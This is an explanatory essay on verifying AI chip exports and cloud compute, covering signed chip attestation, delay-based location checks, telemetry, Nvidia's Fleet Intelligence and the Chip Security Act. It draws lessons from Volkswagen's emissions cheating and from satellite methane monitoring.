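An accurate, untampered instrument can still mislead a regulator. American carmakers test their own new models on rollers in a laboratory and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. The speeds and duration of the test are public. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. However often the EPA repeated the laboratory test, it would have got the same clean result.

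The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. It expected to show that diesels sold in America were clean. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although they had passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The third, a BMW, mostly complied.

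The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that the update did little. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. It did so only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels, which threatened a year's sales. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of 2.8 billion dollars.

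Afterwards the EPA warned carmakers that it would also test cars under other driving conditions, and the European Union added tests on the road. Both changes made the official test harder to recognise. A standard check of a data centre on an agreed date would have the same weakness as the EPA's old test.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Oil and gas companies have mostly estimated their leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, instead of measuring them. In *Progress on data and lingering uncertainties*, the International Energy Agency scales up the emissions reported by companies in a United Nations reporting partnership to the whole industry. This gives about 5 million tonnes of methane a year, roughly 95 percent less than the agency's own estimate.

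Companies that join such a partnership may be cleaner than the rest, so underreporting by members need not explain the whole gap. But *Invisible but not unseen*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), compared members' reports with the corresponding methane in the atmosphere and found the reports significantly too low. Members are now moving to real measurements, and *More action on methane emissions needed*, in Oil Review Middle East, reports that a third of the world's oil and gas production is reported this way or soon will be. UNEP reviews the figures and compares them with satellite data and field studies.

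A second measure also needs testing. In 2025 researchers released methane 481 times at a site in Arizona as 11 satellites passed overhead, and 15 teams independently estimated from the images whether gas was escaping and how much. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that the dedicated sensors caught nearly all the releases on clear days. Under ideal conditions, the minimum flow they reliably detected was about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour. They can still miss smaller leaks and leaks under cloud.

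Satellite images can expose large omissions in a company's reports. Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026) summarises a study by two campaign groups, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project. The groups linked 166 large plumes, seen between January 2025 and April 2026, to 121 oil and gas sites in New Mexico, then searched the operators' reports to the state.

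- At sites with air permits, only 2 percent of the plumes overlapped with an excess emission that the operator had reported.
- At sites that reported venting and flaring (releasing or burning off gas), only 10 percent of the plumes coincided with a significant event reported for the same day.
- Among sites that filed monthly totals, 47 percent reported venting no gas at all that month.

The groups campaign against the industry, and the figures do not show that operators lied. A broken valve can leak for days before anyone notices, and an accidental leak may not belong in a venting report. But a third of the plumes exceeded 500 kilograms an hour, far above the minimum the satellites can reliably detect, so faint or doubtful images cannot explain the mismatch. Whatever the reason, a state that relied on the operators' filings would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

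Someone still has to repair a methane leak after a satellite detects it. UNEP's satellite alert system has sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries since 2023 and has led to just over 40 verified repairs, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Only 13 percent of the alerts get any response. A single response can matter a lot, though, since one of the repairs closed an Algerian leak that had lasted for decades.

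*New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports a better response rate for Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that sent 460 notices to American companies in 2026. About half of them replied. The head of Carbon Mapper blames uneven penalties and a lack of staff in the states. In October 2026 President Trump announced he was terminating his predecessor's methane rules, and the European Parliament voted to delay the EU's by three years, so operators on both continents now have less reason to answer.

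### Four conditions for trusting an instrument

| Condition | Evidence from pollution control | Equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected party cannot influence the instrument or its keeper | Cities won over the contractors who ran their stations | The power company's meter, rather than the provider's own |
| Officials receive the raw readings | Automation exposed a quarter or more of the cities' pollution | Hourly figures for each hall, rather than a yearly total |
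| An independent second measure exists | Only a road test revealed Volkswagen's software | Chip sales records or unannounced visits |
| A bad reading has consequences | Few methane alerts led to repairs | Loss of a licence or of new chips |

The largest measured gain, in the Chinese cities, came while the cities still maintained the stations, but machines now produced the figures instead of officials with careers to protect. Regulators could therefore improve cloud reporting a good deal by requiring automatic readings even from equipment the provider owns, possibly including the chips. The provider would probably look for ways around the instruments, as the cities did.

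Pollution law limits a quantity that a machine can measure, so a good monitor can replace nearly the whole report. The November 2026 rule depends on both the amount of computing and the nationality of the company using it. Instruments could replace the part of a provider's report that covers the amount of computing, but the provider would still have to find out who its customer is.

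## Logs kept by the chips themselves

AI chips constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, mainly so that technicians can spot faults. Engineers call such automatically transmitted readings telemetry. If officials could receive telemetry that the cloud provider couldn't alter, they wouldn't have to ask the provider how many chips it runs, where they are or how heavily they are used. This is difficult to arrange because the provider owns the building, the network and the computer around the chip.

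### How a chip signs a statement

The usual solution is a digital signature, which works in four steps.

1. At the factory, the maker builds a secret number, the private key, into the chip and issues a certificate for a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key can make one.
2. Later, whoever is checking the chip has a server send it a random number that the server has never used before.
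3. The chip computes a short code from its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), adds the random number and signs the result.
4. The server checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the firmware code with a list of approved versions.

The reply is an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. It travels over the provider's network, so the provider can block it, but any change would invalidate the signature. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old reply.

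This attestation shows only that a genuine chip with approved firmware produced the reply. A log would also need signed readings of the chip's past activity. Each chip could keep a running total of its arithmetic operations that never decreases, and sign the total once a day. An H100 at 34 percent of its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^20 operations a week. If a provider blocked the messages for three weeks to hide a customer, such a chip's next signed total would be about 6 × 10^20 higher than the last. If the chip instead signed a separate reading for each day, the provider could blame the three-week gap on a network fault.

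The scheme fails if someone copies the private key out of the chip, because any computer could then sign readings as that chip. People with physical access to protected hardware have repeatedly defeated its protections, and a cloud provider keeps its chips for years without outside supervision. Each chip has its own key, so a laboratory that extracted one key a day would need 27 years for 10,000 chips. A firmware flaw that let the operator sign false readings would be far more serious, because it would work on every chip at once.

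One proposal for making these logs harder to tamper with is to seal the chip and its logging circuit in a case with sensors that erase the key when someone opens it. If a faulty sensor erased the key, an honest owner would be left with a working chip that looks smuggled. A simpler seal that shows visible damage after tampering avoids this problem, but it helps only if an inspector checks it.

### Turning delay into distance

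The time a signed reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, a thousandth of a second. It has to reach the chip and come back, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a ping, a short message asking for a reply, to a chip that should be in southern Malaysia. If the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because a signal in fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious checker would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100. The limit would then be 600 kilometres,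 which still rules out Shenzhen.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. If he leaves a decoy computer in Malaysia, it has to forward each request to the real chip in China and wait for the signature, unless he has extracted the chip's key. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, though a slow one proves little because cables take detours and networks get busy. The checker can ping the chip many times and keep the fastest reply, and can use several servers to narrow down its location.

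*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that timing is the most promising method of verifying a chip's location. Timing is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to falsify. A design document with the same title draws on interviews with seven professors and calls such a system practical.

The most thorough assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, is more reserved. The report, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. The researchers prefer a central ping system to other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. Pings would also cost less than site visits as the number of chips grows. But the researchers think pings have significant shortcomings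 that have received too little attention, and they would use them to generate leads for inspectors rather than to settle cases.

CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres on the same industrial estate.

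Location checks would be most useful against physical smuggling and would not help against remote renting. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so a chip there would take at least 50 milliseconds to answer a server in Mumbai over fibre, or 33 by radio. With such a check, officials could have noticed the smuggling after the first shipment.

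### Telling training from other work

Telemetry can also give clues about how customers use the chips. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips each process some data, exchange their results and start the next round together, so their power draw rises and falls in step, often for weeks. When the company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with users' daily activity, and the chips spend more time fetching data from memory. Software can learn to recognise these patterns without seeing the customer's code or data.

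The 95 percent accuracy reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is high, but it would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large customers are training models, and that the software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would flag about 48 customers who are training and about 48 who are not, so about half of the flags would be wrong. Officials could use such a list to decide whom to question but not whom to fine. Repeating the test every day may not help much, because work that resembles training today will probably still resemble it tomorrow.

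The November 2026 rule needs a finer distinction because its exemption depends on the type of model, and companies train recommender systems as well as language models. Many recommenders look up users and products in enormous tables, so they tend to use more memory and less arithmetic than language models. Newer ones often resemble language models internally, which makes the two harder to tell apart, and a customer could run a little recommender work alongside something else.

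The amount of computing is easier to estimate, provided that the counter measures the right thing. The utilisation figure that operators usually quote is the share of time in which a chip was running any program at all. Suppose that 1,000 H100s run for 30 days at 95 percent utilisation but average 34 percent of their peak speed. They perform about 9 × 10^23 operations, but an official who assumed 95 percent of peak speed would get 2.5 × 10^24, nearly three times the true total. Newer counters give a better estimate by measuring how much of the time the arithmetic circuits are active.

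The rule's threshold depends on how much computing power the data centre provides, not on how heavily the chips are used. A list of valid signatures from different chips would therefore give officials most of what they need.

Officials could also use logs to check what a provider reports about its customers. Suppose a neocloud declares two unrelated tenants with 400 H100s each, both well below the threshold. If telemetry shows all 800 chips working in step and exchanging data, they are almost certainly running one job. Together they provide 12.6 million units of processing performance, just over the threshold. The logs would not name the customer, but officials would know which two ownership files to compare.

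### Fleet Intelligence

The largest publicly known system of this kind is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centre operators keep their chips in good working order. The company said that customers would install the software themselves and that it would not be able to change how the chips worked. It also said its chips contained no tracking hardware, back doors or kill switches (remote off switches).

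According to the technical description Nvidia published when the service became generally available, a small program on each server collects readings from the chips and the network and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs.

- The readings cover power, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic, errors, and the links between chips.
- Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks each chip's integrity. The chip signs evidence about its configuration, and Nvidia compares this with the expected values and records a pass or a fail.
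- Operators can see their chips grouped by site and download reports that include the integrity results.

The service has several gaps for export officials. Nvidia describes signing only the integrity evidence, not the readings of power and use. The program that collects those readings runs on the operator's own server, and Nvidia has published its code for customers to inspect, so an operator could in principle run an altered copy that reported less activity. The integrity check also works only on Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. A data centre full of H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, could therefore send telemetry with no signatures.

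It is also unclear how the service establishes where a chip is. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service groups servers by the location under which the operator enrolled them, and the description doesn't mention signal delay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses both telemetry and delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. If the service relies only on the location the operator entered, it is relying on a self-report. The 20-mile figure comes from CSET's work on pings in general, and no published test gives the accuracy of Fleet Intelligence.

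On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said it covered over 100,000 data centre chips and that the number was growing. That is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, a count that includes other makers' chips.

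The announcement gives no start date. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't listed the chip models covered or explained what will happen to operators that refuse. Nvidia also hasn't said whether officials will see the data outside an audit. For now, the operator presents the evidence, as with a provider's report. To rule out editing, an official would have to get the records from Nvidia instead of accepting the operator's copy.

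### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip had gone illegally to a forbidden destination.

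Commerce could choose among very different mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, lists inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chips. The attestations are the companies' own assurances and are not signed by a chip.

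- If Commerce chose company attestations, officials would be back to relying on reports from firms that profit from the chips.
- Inspections would be better, but the committee's text calls for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since otherwise operators can prepare for them. She says she has no legal background, but the history of supervised audits and emissions tests supports her.
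- Location signals are the strictest option. A chip would have to signal its location when it comes online, which would catch smuggled chips only if officials also had a way to notice chips that never reported.

None of the three would reveal remote customers, because the bill concerns chips that end up in the wrong place. The bill also seems to exclude chips already abroad, unless someone moves them. Avellar and Grunewald think officials could have several verification methods working in about a year, so the deadline looks realistic for new shipments.

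The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government 12 million dollars through 2031, if Congress provided the money. The estimate does not include costs to chip makers and data centres.

In early December the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members want the group included in the defence bill, but the brief report doesn't list which bills are in it.

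### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

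Foster wants the bill to pass, and he acknowledges that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia had earlier confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The association speaks for many companies, some of which may have no signing hardware or servers for checking replies, and "potentially infeasible" does not mean impossible. Nvidia could also be able to locate its newest chips but doubt that it could locate every older one. But 18 days after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require a location tool for a whole class of customers, which it would hardly have done if it thought the basic task impossible.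 The remaining doubts are about whether location checks are reliable against a determined smuggler, and nobody has published a large test in which people tried to cheat.

Critics also doubt that location tracking could work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. If all 20 million advanced chips answered one ping a day, the servers would handle about 230 replies a second, an ordinary load for a website. Following up the replies would be harder. If one chip in 1,000 wrongly appeared to be out of place each month, officials would have 20,000 false leads, though many would come from the same few data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained, so the Bureau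 would need to group the leads by site and ignore the weak ones.

### What the logs leave out

A signed log could answer some of the officials' questions much better than others.

| What officials want to know | What a signed log could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | A count of different signatures | Chips that someone never switched on or enrolled |
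| Where are they? | The area, to within about 20 miles | The exact building |
| How much computing was done? | A running total for each chip | Nothing important, if the counter is accurate |
| What kind of work was it? | A probable category | Work that a customer has disguised |
| Who was the customer? | Which chips worked together | The name and the ultimate owner |

A chip processes whatever the server sends it and has no record of who paid for the work. The operator's software assigns chips to tenants, so any customer name in the log would come from the operator.

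One way to link logs to customers would be to require each large tenant to get a digital certificate from an independent firm that had checked who owns the tenant. The tenant would use the certificate to sign its request for chips, and the chips would record the certificate in their logs. An operator could still run a hidden customer's work under an approved customer's certificate, but only with that customer's help or by using a stolen certificate. The system would also depend on the firm checking ownership properly.

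The operator can also cut the chips' connection so that they stop reporting. Network faults and repairs will stop some chips from reporting even when the operator is hiding nothing, so officials would need to decide how many missing reports to tolerate. Suppose 2 percent of chips normally fail to report in any week. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is 200. A hidden customer using 800 disconnected chips would raise the figure to 1,000, or 10 percent, which should prompt a visit. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same customer would raise it only from 2 to 2.8 percent, which officials could mistake for normal variation. A rule that every chip must report at least once a month would catch both cases, because repairs seldom last that long, but only if the operator were penalized when a chip missed the deadline.

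### The chip maker's conflict of interest

When the chips keep the logs, much of the trust once placed in the cloud provider must be placed in the chip maker instead. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia issues the certificates, writes the firmware, sets the expected values, and runs the service that records a pass or a fail. Nvidia also sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the operators it checks. An operator with 10,000 chips has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, much of it with Nvidia, and may want more next year.

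Nvidia loses little by reporting a customer when chips are scarce, because it can sell them to someone else, but when chips are plentiful it loses the sale. It also has a reason not to search very hard for diverted chips, because a log showing thousands of them in China would strengthen the case in Congress for tighter limits on all its exports. That motive calls for some caution about its 2025 report that it had no evidence of diversion.

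The subject dominated a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators of both parties also asked him about smuggling and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

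As part of the safeguards, Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. These are sensible steps, and Nvidia has far more to lose from a scandal than a neocloud does. But the officer may have to stop Nvidia's sales while working for Nvidia and reporting to its chief executive.

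### Who should hold the keys and the data

Only the chip maker can put the private keys into its chips, but others can check the signatures, because public keys are not secret. If Nvidia gave the Bureau a list of the public keys of all the chips it had exported, the Bureau or anyone it trusted could send the pings and verify the replies. Nvidia could not then overlook an awkward result, because others would see it too. The Bureau would still have to trust Nvidia to put honest firmware in the chips and to keep no spare copies of the keys. Cheating on either would be very risky for Nvidia, because a rival or researcher might find out by taking a chip apart.

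| Who checks the replies | Who could overlook a bad result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with the maker's tool | The operator | Little better than a self-report |
| The chip maker | The maker | It profits from the customer |
| An independent body | That body | Someone has to pay and supervise it |
| The Bureau | The Bureau | Foreign customers may refuse to connect |

CSET recommends that an independent body, certified by the Bureau, run the servers that send pings and collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That could be the Bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without a record of where each chip should be, a server could show that a chip was in Thailand, but nobody would know that it should have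 been in Norway. Under the plan, companies would first try their own methods, and the Bureau could then require the ones that worked.

An independent body could also have conflicts of interest. If the chip makers chose it and negotiated its fee, it would be in the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. A fixed levy on each exported chip would avoid this. A levy of 10 dollars on 2 million chips a year would raise 20 million dollars, which might pay for the servers and a small staff but not for many inspections. Like accredited auditors, the body should also sell no other services to the firms it checks.

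Some supporters of the Chip Security Act prefer to leave the data with companies. One of them, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, responds to fears of surveillance by saying that firms would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Government agencies would get no live feed. This protects customers' privacy, but the company would decide what counted as credible evidence against its own customer. The government could instead have the independent body tell officials only about chips that failed a fixed test, such as two missed months or a reply from too far away, which would keep most of the privacy without giving the company that choice.

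### Privacy, security and sovereignty

The privacy objection is stronger against telemetry than against location checks. A ping reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is. Hourly readings of power and activity could expose the same trade secrets as a customer's chip count, in much more detail. Nvidia would see these readings even for customers who compete with it or with companies it has invested in. The log could reveal less if the chip sent only a monthly total and stored the detailed readings, which an inspector could request if the total looked wrong.

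Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" because hackers could use it too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a good reason not to build remote off switches into chips that run hospitals and banks. It applies much less to a signed reply, which gives whoever requested it no control over the chip. The CAIS Action Fund similarly distinguishes the bill from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device with a built-in way for the American government to decrypt messages. A location check decrypts nothing, but software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and operators who keep their most sensitive servers off the internet would need another method, such as inspection.

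Opponents also worry that a feature for tracking chips could later be used to control them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can already restrict where a chip works, as well as show where a manufacturer shipped it. A law could ban using the feature for control, and independent engineers could examine the firmware to check whether the maker had complied.

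Sovereignty is harder to address through engineering. A Malaysian or French data centre may not want to send an American company or agency a record of its activity, and its country's law may forbid it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises the questions of whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology and whether they can replace enforcement by institutions. Buyers who lose that trust could turn to Chinese chips, which would send no logs to Washington.

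A host country could run the servers that ping chips on its territory and share only the failed checks with the Bureau. The country would keep control of the data, and its servers would be close enough to the chips for precise timing. This would work less well where the government wants the data centres' business more than it wants to help American officials. The Bureau could ask such a country to accept a second server run by a neutral body, or count its lack of cooperation against it when deciding whether to license more chips.
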